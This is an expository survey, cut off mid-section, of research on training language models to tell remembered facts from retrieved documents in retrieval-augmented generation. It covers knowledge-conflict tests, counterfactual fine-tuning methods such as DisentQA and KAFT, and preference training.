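# Training language models to tell what they remember from what they read, and its effect on retrieval-augmented generation

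## Two places an answer can come from, and what it means to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each token depending on all the text before it. Its answer to a question can draw on two sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text in the model's input when it answers, including any supplied documents. Many products now search a collection of documents and put the results into the context before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers of these products usually want the answers to be based on the documents, but they cannot easily check whether they are. Since 2021, researchers have tried to make models distinguish the two sources by fine-tuning them, which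 means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### How each source reaches the answer

Language models learn facts during training because knowing them helps predict the next token. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *How do language models learn facts?* by training a small network on invented biographies, each giving a person six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The test sentences used wordings that the network had not seen for that person, so memorising the training sentences word for word did not help. The network first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and only afterwards did it begin to link attributes to individuals. During the plateau, it formed the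 internal circuits that retrieve a fact when given a name. The facts are stored largely in the network's feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table with names as keys. The network began giving confident wrong answers about people absent from the data as soon as it gained real knowledge, so a fluent answer without a document does not prove that the model learned the fact.

What a model knows also depends on how it is tested. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. Most work on document use measures parametric knowledge by the closed-book answer, the one a model gives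 with no document supplied, which misses anything the model can recognise but not produce.

A model can also answer from documents that are retrieved and added to its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced RAG by joining a pre-trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and fine-tuning the combination. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for software developers, describes a current version. By default, the system cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, and turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A search compares the user's query with these embeddings and returns at most ten chunks unless the developer asks for more. The developer then passes the chunks to the model along with the original question, without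 changing the model's weights.

A model uses its weights to read a document, so its answer always depends on both the weights and the context. A workable meaning of "the answer came from the document" is that a different document would have produced a different answer. The text of the answer does not show whether this is true, and that difficulty was the starting point for *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to train a model to give one answer from its weights and another from the context. A citation does not show it either, because a page can support an answer that the model would have given without it.

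### One question, four documents

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on a model whose closed-book answer to "How long do I have to return this?" is 30 days. The shop's search system may give the model a page with the same return period, a page with a 14-day period, a page about delivery charges, or nothing.

| What the search system supplies | If the assistant answers "30 days" | If the assistant answers "14 days" |
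|---|---|---|
| A page with a 30-day period | Either source could have produced it | Neither source supports it |
| A page with a 14-day period | Memory won | The page won |
| A page about delivery charges | Memory | An invention |
| No page | Memory | An invention |

An observer can tell the source from the answer only with the 14-day page. This is why so much of the research uses knowledge conflicts, cases where the document and the model's memory give different answers. When the page agrees with memory, it is unclear even what it would mean for the answer to have a single source. Replacing that page with a 14-day page may change the answer, which suggests that the answer came from the page, but removing the page leaves the answer at 30, which suggests that it came from memory. When models are asked where such an answer came from, their replies can differ even if the answer stays the same.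 In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), the model answers "Paris" with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, but names the document as its source only when it supports the answer.

How the assistant should respond to the delivery page depends on policy. If a shop wants only documented answers, the assistant should say that the page does not cover returns. A general-purpose assistant should probably keep its answer of 30 days. A model's ability to do this is its robustness to irrelevant documents, and models don't automatically have it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave Llama2-7B a single off-topic passage and a choice of answers. The model kept its closed-book answer 6.3% of the time and chose one suggested by the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. The version of ChatGPT tested mostly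 chose "uncertain". Both models are old, but the results show that models can respond very differently to an irrelevant passage.

### Faithful answers and true ones

An answer is faithful if the supplied document supports it, and factually accurate if it is true. Suppose the shop changed its policy from 14 days to 30 last month and nobody updated the page. An assistant that answers "14 days" is faithful but wrong. One that answers "30 days" is accurate but unfaithful, and probably right by luck, since it got the number from training and not from last month's change.

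Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall a public case from May 2024, when a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice was faithful to a retrieved page, which happened to be a joke in a forum thread. Their argument is that no fixed ranking of the two sources can be correct everywhere. Score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and let π be the share of cases in which the document's answer is right. Any rule that ignores π then has the expected score

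S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

a straight line between its score when documents are always right, S(1), and its score when they are always wrong, S(0). They tested this with a set of questions in which they changed only the context. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 (on a scale from −100 to 100) when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Take 70 and −70 as round figures. Such a method earns 56 points where nine documents in ten are right and nothing at all where half of them are. The same model with no context was right about as often as it was wrong, for a score near zero, so following the documents pays wherever they are right more than about half the time. A well-kept policy page clears that bar easily, and the open web clears it for some questions and not for others. The practical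 upshot is that "more faithful" counts as an improvement only relative to a particular collection of documents.

### Three abilities

Studies in this field often speak of models "distinguishing" or "disentangling" their sources, and they test at least three different things under those words.

Telling the sources apart can mean preferring the right one, so that the assistant says 14 days when the page is current but keeps to 30 when the page is about delivery. It can also mean answering from either source on request, giving 14 when asked what the page says and 30 when asked what it would have said without the page. Finally, it can mean correctly reporting, after answering, whether the answer came from the page or from the assistant's own knowledge.

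These do not necessarily come together, which is easiest to see with preference. A model can score perfectly on conflicts by copying the document, without any grasp of what it would otherwise have answered. Aharoni and colleagues trained models to give two labelled answers, one "contextual" and one "parametric". On altered passages, one model's contextual answer matched the passage 76.92% of the time, but its parametric answer was identical to the contextual one in 92.45% of cases, so it had learned to follow documents without learning to separate what it read from what it remembered.

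The reverse gap also exists, where a model has both answers available and still defaults to the worse one. Pham and Tran took questions that their models answered correctly on their own and supplied a wrong context. Although the instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0%. When the researchers first had each model write short notes on what it knew, and then gave it those notes along with the context, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

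The clearest recent evidence on reporting comes from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026). The study gave five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with a document arguing for a wrong option, and kept only questions that every model had answered correctly without the document. On most of the question sets, the models adopted the document's answer in the majority of cases. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, so a user reading one of the rest would have no hint that a second answer existed. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. Mentioning a conflict is a looser requirement than naming the source of an answer, and a model could do either without the other. A model's source report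 can also change without its answer changing. Afendulev and colleagues could reverse the report by editing the model's internal state after the answer was complete.

So a result on one ability is weak evidence about the others. A claim that training "teaches a model to tell memory from text" means little unless we know which ability the researchers measured.

### Building a conflict on purpose

The standard test uses many generated pages like the shop's 14-day page. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), and most later tests are either copies of it or responses to it.

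The procedure starts with a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer. Software that recognises names checks that a is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and discards the item otherwise. It then picks a replacement a′ of the same type, usually from the answers to other questions in the dataset, and swaps it in wherever a occurs. The altered passage c′ is a counterfactual document, meaning one that supports an answer other than the true one. In the paper's example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage describes the country declaring war on Germany in April 1917, and the edit changes Germany to Taiwan. The model then receives q and c′, and its answer is classed as original (Germany), substitute (Taiwan) or other.

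The summary figure is the memorisation ratio,

M = original / (original + substitute),

where a high value means that the model tends to override the page. Some made-up counts show how it behaves.

| Illustrative counts for 200 questions | Original | Substitute | Other | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 120 | 50 | 30 / 150 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 150 | 10 / 50 = 0.20 |

The two models get the same ratio, even though B is close to useless on edited passages. The formula ignores "other" answers, which were common in the original experiments and often made up. For example, when a passage was edited to say that the name of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird".

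Longpre and colleagues ran the test on T5, a text generator, after fine-tuning it to answer questions from retrieved passages. The version trained on Google search questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to 50% or more as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because a model learns to answer without the passages when they often lack the answer.

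To remedy this, they added edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. On search questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on unedited news articles, which the model had not trained on, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can shift a model's preference. It has no bearing on the other two abilities, because the training always rewarded the answer on the page.

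### Where the test goes wrong

Edited passages are often incoherent. Xie and colleagues give the example of a text about Washington, D.C. that was changed to make London the capital of the USA but still places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which may mean that it favoured memory over the text or that it reacted sensibly to a garbled page. Human graders had found that 84% of the substitutions in the 2021 study read well, against 98% for the unedited passages, but they were asked only whether the name fitted grammatically, as London does. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write a new passage supporting the false answer. When the models were given two such passages and none opposing them, the memorisation ratio on questions about well-known and obscure entities was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The poor quality of the edited passages therefore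 explains much of the earlier finding that models stick to what they remember.

A larger study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), supports this. It tested 31 models and compared a bare false statement ("The capital of Poland is London") with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens built around it. The passage made the false answer more probable on every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. But on the larger models of the Pythia family, placing unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question also made the false answer more probable, so coherence cannot fully explain the effect in those models. On many other models, the same filler made the false answer less probable.

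The other main weakness is that the 2021 procedure never checks whether the model had learned the original fact. It keeps an item if the model answers correctly with the unedited passage in view, which a model can do by copying. If the model also copies the substituted name, the test counts this as reading overriding memory, even when the model had no memory of the fact. In the illustrative counts above, suppose that 60 of Model A's 120 substitute answers concern facts it never learned. Without them, its ratio is 30 / 90, or 0.33 instead of 0.20. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of the lowest range of the ratio. Fouilhé and colleagues found real instances in the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2, which almost never overrode a false statement about who wrote a book and could not name a single author correctly when asked without one. A simple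 fix is to get the model's closed-book answer first and discard facts it has not learned, as both Xie and colleagues and Luo and colleagues do.

Even a clean test measures a model together with a prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question moved the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, more than the change reported for most training methods. A before-and-after comparison that uses a single template could therefore reflect the choice of template. Substitution is still used because it is easy to run and leaves no doubt about which source each answer came from. *MemoReason* (2026) applies a version of it, with fictitious names, to models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

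Augenstein's group compared synthetic test sets with evidence retrieved for real claims. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that outright conflicts were rare in the retrieved text, and that models rejected the supplied context less often than the synthetic sets suggested. A memorisation ratio measures what a model does when its memory conflicts with the retrieved page, so how much the ratio matters to a shop's customers depends on how often such conflicts occur.

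## Supervised training on documents with altered facts

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on questions it could always answer by copying from the document. The training included no documents that lacked the answer, and it never required the model to give the answer it remembered alongside the one in the document. In 2022, two groups independently tried to fix this by adding new kinds of documents to the training data. The models they used are long out of date, but later work followed their designs.

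### Two answers from one model

To train T5 to give both a contextual and a parametric answer, Aharoni and colleagues used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each with a passage that contains the answer. From one question and its passage they made up to four training examples. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" the four were:

| Form of document | What the passage contains | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
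|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Ukraine borders seven countries, including Romania and Belarus | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | Brazil borders the same seven countries | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Nothing | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | A description of a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The counterfactual passage comes from the 2021 swapping procedure, which works only when the answer is a named entity. The training set therefore contained only 30,653 counterfactual examples, compared with 85,540 of each of the other forms. The test set contained 1,365 questions, each in all four forms.

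The researchers trained several versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5 to find out which part of their method was responsible for the results. Some versions trained on only part of the mixture, and some gave one answer instead of two. The figures below are percentages.

| Documents in training | Answers given | Follows an altered passage | Abstains on a random document | Both answers identical on an altered passage |
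|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | One | 66.81 | – | – |
| Factual, counterfactual | One | 79.63 | – | – |
| Factual, counterfactual | Two | 76.92 | – | 92.45 |
| Factual, empty, random | One | 69.30 | 27.69 | – |
| Factual, empty, random | Two | 64.62 | 35.60 | 99.71 |
| All four | One | 84.98 | 99.34 | – |
| All four | Two | 84.91 | 99.49 | 18.46 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model followed about two-thirds of altered passages. Training on all four forms raised this to 85%, whether the model wrote one answer or two. The two scores, 84.98% and 84.91%, differ by a single question out of 1,365. The gain in faithfulness therefore came from the data, and a developer who only wants the model to follow the passage doesn't need the second answer. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell slightly, from 79.34% to 78.32% with one answer and 78.10% with two.

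The two-answer version trained without altered passages abstained only 35.60% of the time, even though it, like every model with an abstention figure, had trained on 85,540 random documents with "unanswerable" as the target. Whenever it failed to abstain, it gave the same response for both answers. For example, when asked who won the 2018 women's Royal Rumble and shown an unrelated passage, it gave "Naomi" as both answers, though Asuka won and Naomi only took part. The answer came from the unrelated passage in 176 of its 879 failures and seems to have come from memory in the rest.

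A likely explanation is that the model's memory agrees with unaltered passages, so it can give the contextual answer from memory and still score well. On altered passages, answering from memory gives the wrong contextual answer. A model that has to find its answer in the passage can also detect when the passage has none. The result for the smaller T5-Large is consistent with this explanation, since it had memorized much less and abstained 63.81% of the time under the same training without altered passages.

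The last column shows how often a model repeats its first answer as its second. As noted in the previous section, the model trained only on factual and counterfactual passages did this 92.45% of the time, even though its training examples had asked for different answers to altered passages. Adding empty and random documents to the training data cut the rate to 18.46%. The mix of examples may explain much of the change, since repeating the first answer is correct for 74% of training examples in the smaller mixture but only 30% in the full one. The researchers also picked each model's final checkpoint by its performance on unaltered passages, where repeating the first answer does not lower the score.

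### What the second answer contains

In the full two-answer model, the parametric answer could change with the passage even though the weights stayed the same, so it did not come from the weights alone. One test question asked for the guy on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. The model's parametric answer was Scott Disick when it was given the original passage and Kanye West when it was given the altered one, although the edit changed only a third man's name. Both answers are reasonable, since both men appear prominently on the show.

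The accuracy figures show the same dependence on a larger scale. The parametric answer was correct about as often with no document (31.14%) as with a random one (30.18%), as one would hope. Accuracy rose to 44.69% with an altered passage and 74.87% with an unaltered one. The last figure is unsurprising, because the model was trained to give the same answer in both slots whenever the passage was unaltered. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose on altered passages because the model picks up hints from the text. For example, a passage that says Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia and Hungary contains plenty of evidence that the replaced country is Ukraine.

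Some of the answers that seem to come from the model's pretraining were learned during fine-tuning. The researchers separated out test questions whose answers had never appeared as answers in the fine-tuning data. On those questions, parametric accuracy fell from 31.14% to 7.40% with no document, and from 44.69% to 12.72% with altered passages. Only 18% of the parametric answers on altered passages had not been answers in the fine-tuning data, so the model mostly chose from answers it had met during fine-tuning, and only a minority clearly came from pretraining.

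The model sometimes repeated the page's altered answer as its answer from memory, and sometimes gave its remembered answer as the page's. When a passage was edited to credit psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" for both answers. When a table was edited to put Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, it gave "Johnny Depp" for both. In other cases it kept the two answers separate. For example, it gave Freddie Highmore as the first man on the moon according to the page and Neil Armstrong from memory.

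The parametric answer may still be useful for detecting conflicts between a page and what the model learned. The model's two answers differed on 81.54% of altered passages and only 6.45% of unaltered ones, so a disagreement is decent evidence of a conflict. The strength of that evidence depends on how common conflicts are. If one page in twenty conflicts with what the model learned, these rates imply that about 40% of disagreements would reflect real conflicts. A disagreement is also more reliable as a sign of conflict than the parametric answer is as a replacement for the page's answer, since the parametric answer both differed from the page and was wrong on at least 37% of altered passages.

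These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the test passages came from the same editing procedure as the training passages. The full model was more accurate on altered passages (84.91%) than on genuine ones (78.10%), which is odd for a reading test. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to recognise text that reads unnaturally. Every passage they supplied either was known to contain the answer or had no connection to the question, so the experiment did not test passages that are on topic but lack the answer, which search systems often return. They trained each configuration only once.

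### A fixed order of priority

Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), the other method from 2022, produces one answer and fixes in advance which source should supply it. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, set the order as

relevant context > parametric knowledge > irrelevant context.

A context is relevant here only if it logically entails an answer to the question. A passage on the right topic can fail this test, and so can one that contains the words of the answer. Let q be the question, c the context, M the model before fine-tuning and M′ the model after it. Let r be 1 if the context is relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant or empty. The training targets are

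r = 1: M′(c + q) = a

r = 0: M′(c + q) = M(q)

where + joins the two texts and a is the answer that the context supports, whether true or altered. The model does not receive r and has to infer it from the question and the context.

In the shop example from the previous section, M answers "30 days" when given no page. M′ should answer "14 days" when given the 14-day page, and "30 days" when given the page about delivery charges. M′ also learns to add a short tag after its answer: "from context", "irrelevant context" or "empty context". Li and colleagues report that the 11-billion-parameter T5 judged relevance with 84% precision and 98% recall on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage. If those figures refer to the relevant class, about one unsuitable passage in five passed as relevant. The tag describes the document, although it resembles a report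 of the answer's source, and nobody checked whether it matched the source that had produced the answer.

Li and colleagues built the training data from four public question sets. To create altered passages, they showed a T5 model several examples of a game of writing fake answers, had it invent false answers, and replaced the true answer throughout each passage. For instance, they changed the location of the final meeting in a text on the end of the Warsaw Pact from Hungary to Russia. Altered passages made up only about 5% of training, based on their published sampling weights.

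Irrelevant contexts were either easy (passages drawn at random) or hard (passages on topic that did not answer the question). Many of the hard ones came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked such cases. One question in it is how British art survived in Normandy, paired with a passage about Norman art in Britain. A T5 model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "stonework or metalwork", taken from the passage, while the KAFT version answered "In museums (irrelevant context)".

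The researchers measured what they call controllability by giving the models altered passages and counting how often the answer followed the passage. They used only questions that all five of their original models answered correctly without a document. This avoids the weakness of the 2021 test, which could count a model as overriding a fact that it had never learned. On PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, KAFT raised controllability 24-fold over ordinary fine-tuning. Because controllability cannot exceed 100%, the ordinarily fine-tuned model can have followed the passage at most about 4% of the time.

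KAFT raised robustness to irrelevant passages to six times that of ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 times that of PaLM before any fine-tuning. This measure is looser than the second training target. A model passed if most of the words in its answer were absent from the irrelevant passage, so an invented wrong answer would pass just as the closed-book answer would. The result therefore shows that KAFT makes models less likely to copy answers from irrelevant passages, but it is weaker evidence that they give the answer they would have given without the passage.

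Teaching a model thousands of false statements might also damage its memory. Li and colleagues checked by asking the training questions again with no document and counting how often the model gave the false answer. The models had learned to follow the altered documents without memorizing much of their content. For the largest PaLM, the rate of false answers went from 0.6% before training to 0.7% after. The largest rise, in a 3-billion-parameter T5, was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

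The study's most practical result comes from training on unaltered documents. In the study's ordinary fine-tuning, the target was the true answer whether or not the passage supported it, as in most question sets. When the passage does not support the answer, this rewards the model for answering from memory with a document in view. Li and colleagues estimated how many supposedly relevant passages failed to support the answer in TriviaQA, one of their four sources, and trained models on progressively cleaner versions of it.

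| Training data, all without altered passages | Unsupported answers among "relevant" passages | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer as target for every passage | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filters for relevance | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| TriviaQA left out | 0% | 52% | 69% |

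Cleaning the data more than tripled controllability in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The last step, leaving out TriviaQA, is harder to interpret than the others because the test passages were altered TriviaQA passages. It removed noisy examples, but also training in giving true answers to similar questions. Still, the trend over the first three rows suggests that carelessly built training sets cause some of the unfaithfulness that altered documents are meant to correct.

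### Whose answer counts as memory

Both methods need a training label for what the model remembers, but they get it from different sources. Aharoni and colleagues use the answer in the dataset. For the border question, the parametric label is "Ukraine", whether or not T5 would have given that answer from memory. The same 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned to answer without documents, answered only 27.69% of the test questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, most of the "parametric" labels were answers that the model could not have produced from memory.

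When training requires a model to output a true answer it does not know, and the passage has been edited to hide that answer, the model does best by looking for clues in the passage. This is probably why the parametric answers were more accurate with an altered passage than with none. The training rewards a good guess at the truth from all the available evidence, which is useful but is not a record of what the model would have said without the passage.

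KAFT uses the model's own closed-book answer as the label, even when it is wrong. To get this answer, the researchers prompted each original model with a few sample questions and answers, including some that showed the model declining to answer a question it did not know. If the model declined, the label became "unsure". "In museums" is similar to these labels because it may be a poor answer to a question about Normandy, but it does not come from the passage. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy could reasonably object to training a model to repeat its own mistakes. But the model's own answer is the better label for teaching it to keep its memory and the passage separate, since it adds no facts that the model lacked.

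It also needs a new dataset for every model, because the labels for one model are wrong for the next. Li and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this, but did not test it. At each training step with an irrelevant document, the model would run once with the document and once without, and the loss would push the first output towards the second. The closed-book label would then change with the model, but training would take more computation.

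KAFT uses the model's closed-book answer as the label only when the document is irrelevant or missing, so the model is never trained to answer "30 days" from memory while reading the page that says 14. KAFT trains the model to prefer the right source, while the two-answer format aims to train it to answer from either source on request. The two methods could be combined by using KAFT's closed-book label as the parametric answer when the passage has been altered, but neither group tried this. KAFT also trains the model to follow a fixed order of priority between sources, whereas later researchers fine-tuned models on an explicit instruction to follow or ignore the document, which lets the user choose.

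### How far the lesson carries

Both experiments tested models on passages much like those they had trained on. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, a wider study of how context reliance rises and then falls during instruction tuning, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested whether altered documents still help in a more ordinary setting, where they are a small part of the general instruction data that turns a raw model into an assistant. They added question-and-passage pairs made by the 2021 swapping procedure to two public instruction sets, Alpaca and TULU. The additions came to 10% of Alpaca's size and 1% of TULU's.

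They then measured context reliance on two kinds of conflict. One test used biographies of 500 real people with details changed by a program, which avoids the incomplete replacements that spoil many passages with swapped facts. The other used altered quotations, where a typical user asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that follows the instruction writes "heavy" instead of "fonder", the ending it remembers.

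Adding the altered documents to Alpaca noticeably improved results on the biographies, while adding them to TULU helped very little. Neither addition helped on the quotations. SQuAD is a standard test in which the passage contains the correct answer word for word. Accuracy on it fell from 76% to 62% with the larger addition to Alpaca and did not change significantly with the smaller one to TULU.

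These results are the main objection to the approach. The failure on quotations matters less for retrieval, because those items contain no document and few users of a shop's assistant will ask it to rewrite proverbs. But it does show that the model learned something narrower than "put the input before memory". It may have learned to extract names from passages, which is all that the swapped examples require.

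The drop on SQuAD is more serious, because answering from a correct page is most of what a retrieval system does. Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop to the altered examples, which discourage true answers, while SQuAD's passages agree with the truth. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that simply copied from the page would do well on SQuAD. The training must have either damaged the model's ability to read the page or taught it to avoid answers it recognised as true.

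Comparison with the 2022 experiments suggests that the rest of the training mixture matters. Altered passages made up about 11% of the examples in the full mixture of Aharoni and colleagues, close to the proportion in the Alpaca experiment, but accuracy on genuine passages fell by only about one point. Their mixture also contained almost three genuine passages for every altered one, with the same kind of question and form of answer, whereas the passages added to Alpaca were all altered. A model trained on both kinds has to read the passage to choose the right answer, while one trained mainly on altered passages can learn that the surprising answer is right. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and tests, and the earlier one took its genuine test passages from the same dataset as its training data. Adding matching genuine passages to the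 Alpaca mixture would help test it.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests a harder skill, which a model cannot imitate by copying. For example, to answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", the model has to accept the false premise about Paris and still remember that the tower is in Paris. Questions like this come up in retrieval whenever a page supplies one fact needed for the answer and the model has to supply the other.

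One experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise to assume. When the premise added something new, fine-tuning on 160 worked examples raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what the model had learned, accuracy was near 50%, the rate for guessing, and fine-tuning improved it only marginally. A set of 160 examples is very small, and some of the questions are debatable. In one, the model has to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and say whether it therefore promotes the growth of cacti. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a large, careful training set would do with a newer model.

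The researchers' other experiment is easier to interpret because they controlled everything the models had learned. They trained small networks from scratch on a set of invented, linked facts until the networks could chain two facts. Then they fine-tuned the networks on chained questions with a false premise. The premise replaced the first link in a third of the questions, replaced the second link in another third, and was irrelevant to the question in the rest.

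The networks quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is correct whenever the premise replaces the second link. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although a third of the fine-tuning examples required this. The same networks reached 100% on another new task that involved no conflict, writing out the intermediate steps of a chain, so general forgetting does not explain the failure.

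This is compatible with the 2022 results, in which models did learn to disregard irrelevant documents, because the tasks differ in how a model can tell that a document is irrelevant. A text about a Hindu epic plainly has nothing to do with the borders of Belarus, but a premise about Paris bears on a question about the Eiffel Tower only if one remembers where the tower stands. The models that Yamin and colleagues trained therefore had to consult their memory to decide whether to override it.

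When the researchers mixed the false-premise examples into the small networks' pretraining, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest group, and it did so sooner when a special token marked those examples. Aharoni and colleagues had proposed the same change, from fine-tuning to pretraining, as future work. Anyone adapting a finished model can't use this method, and it is unknown whether it would work at the scale of a commercial model.

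Training a model to rely on documents can also weaken abilities unrelated to documents. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained the chat model Vicuna-7B on datasets whose answers depend on the supplied text. The model became more faithful to that text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, because scores also fell considerably among answers whose length had hardly changed. These datasets were not built from altered facts, so the loss seems to come from narrow training on documents in general.

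### Larger sets of altered documents

Researchers continue to use the method despite these problems. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a study of faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, cites the finding that fine-tuning can increase a model's reliance on memory. To counteract this, it adds a set of counterfactual examples called ConFiQA to its training data. Altered documents are now a standard part of this kind of training, and recent work has concentrated on supplying more of them.

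*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) presents the largest set discussed here, with 99,094 altered examples obtained by processing 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. That is about three times as many examples as Aharoni and colleagues had for training. The procedure is close to the one from 2021, but the software draws its replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. Processing took about five and a half hours on one machine without a graphics processor. An AI agent carried out the project from idea to draft, while people supervised, checked and revised its work.

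The main improvement is scale. The software discarded 43.3% of the questions, most often because the answer was not a named entity, so descriptions, explanations and yes-or-no answers are still missing, as they were in 2022. It does not update pronouns or abbreviations that refer to the replaced name. Because it picks the replacement at random within a type, it also produces implausible names such as "Amritsar, Illinois" and the "Amritsar White Sox", a baseball team. KAFT, four years earlier, had a language model invent a plausible false answer, which was arguably a better method on this point.

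The quality checks would not catch such cases. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples they audited passed, but the four checks were automatic. They confirmed that the new name was in the passage, that the old one was gone, that the text had changed and that its length was reasonable. All 200 examples came from the SQuAD half. One of the three examples printed in the paper comes from the TriviaQA half. Its answer to a question about the rufiyaa is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage printed with it still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. This may be a mistake in the table. If it is also in the data, the label is an answer that the passage does not support, and that kind of noise made models less faithful in the KAFT experiments.

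The dataset also has fewer kinds of document than the 2022 mixtures. Each record holds an original passage and an altered one, with an answer for each, but no irrelevant or empty document and no closed-book answer from any model. A developer could easily add random passages. Without them, the closest precedent is the version of T5 trained only on factual and counterfactual passages, which followed altered pages fairly well but nearly always gave the same answer twice. A shop that trained its assistant on this dataset alone could expect it to follow the 14-day page more often, but would have no particular reason to expect it to handle the page about delivery charges better.

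Even the first expectation is untested, because Ju and colleagues left both training on the data and evaluation to future work. It is still unknown whether training on 99,094 altered passages teaches a model anything that training on 30,653 did not.

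## Preference and reward training for choosing between document and memory

The supervised training in the previous section used only answers that the model should give. Preference training and reinforcement learning also use answers that it should avoid. Each example in preference training pairs a better answer with a worse one, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program scores them.

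Preference training and reward training both require someone to decide which answer is better. Some researchers reward the document's answer even when it is false, while others reward the true answer even when the document contradicts it.

### One pair of answers, step by step

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the choice between document and memory. DPO is a standard method for training a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One of their questions asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The supplied text falsely states that Moore is American and that the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The preferred answer, y⁺, reasons from the text and gives Komšić, while the rejected answer, y⁻, reasons from the real facts and gives Charles III.

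Let x be the text and question together, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how far the model may move from the original. In words, the loss measures how much more likely each answer has become since training began, and it falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

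The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the Komšić answer 20 times as likely and the Charles III answer a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes log 200, or 5.3, and the loss falls to 0.46. But the loss would also be 0.46 if the Komšić answer became half as likely and the Charles III answer a four-hundredth as likely. DPO therefore guarantees only that the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, and a model could satisfy it while giving a third answer.

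### Rewarding the document's answer

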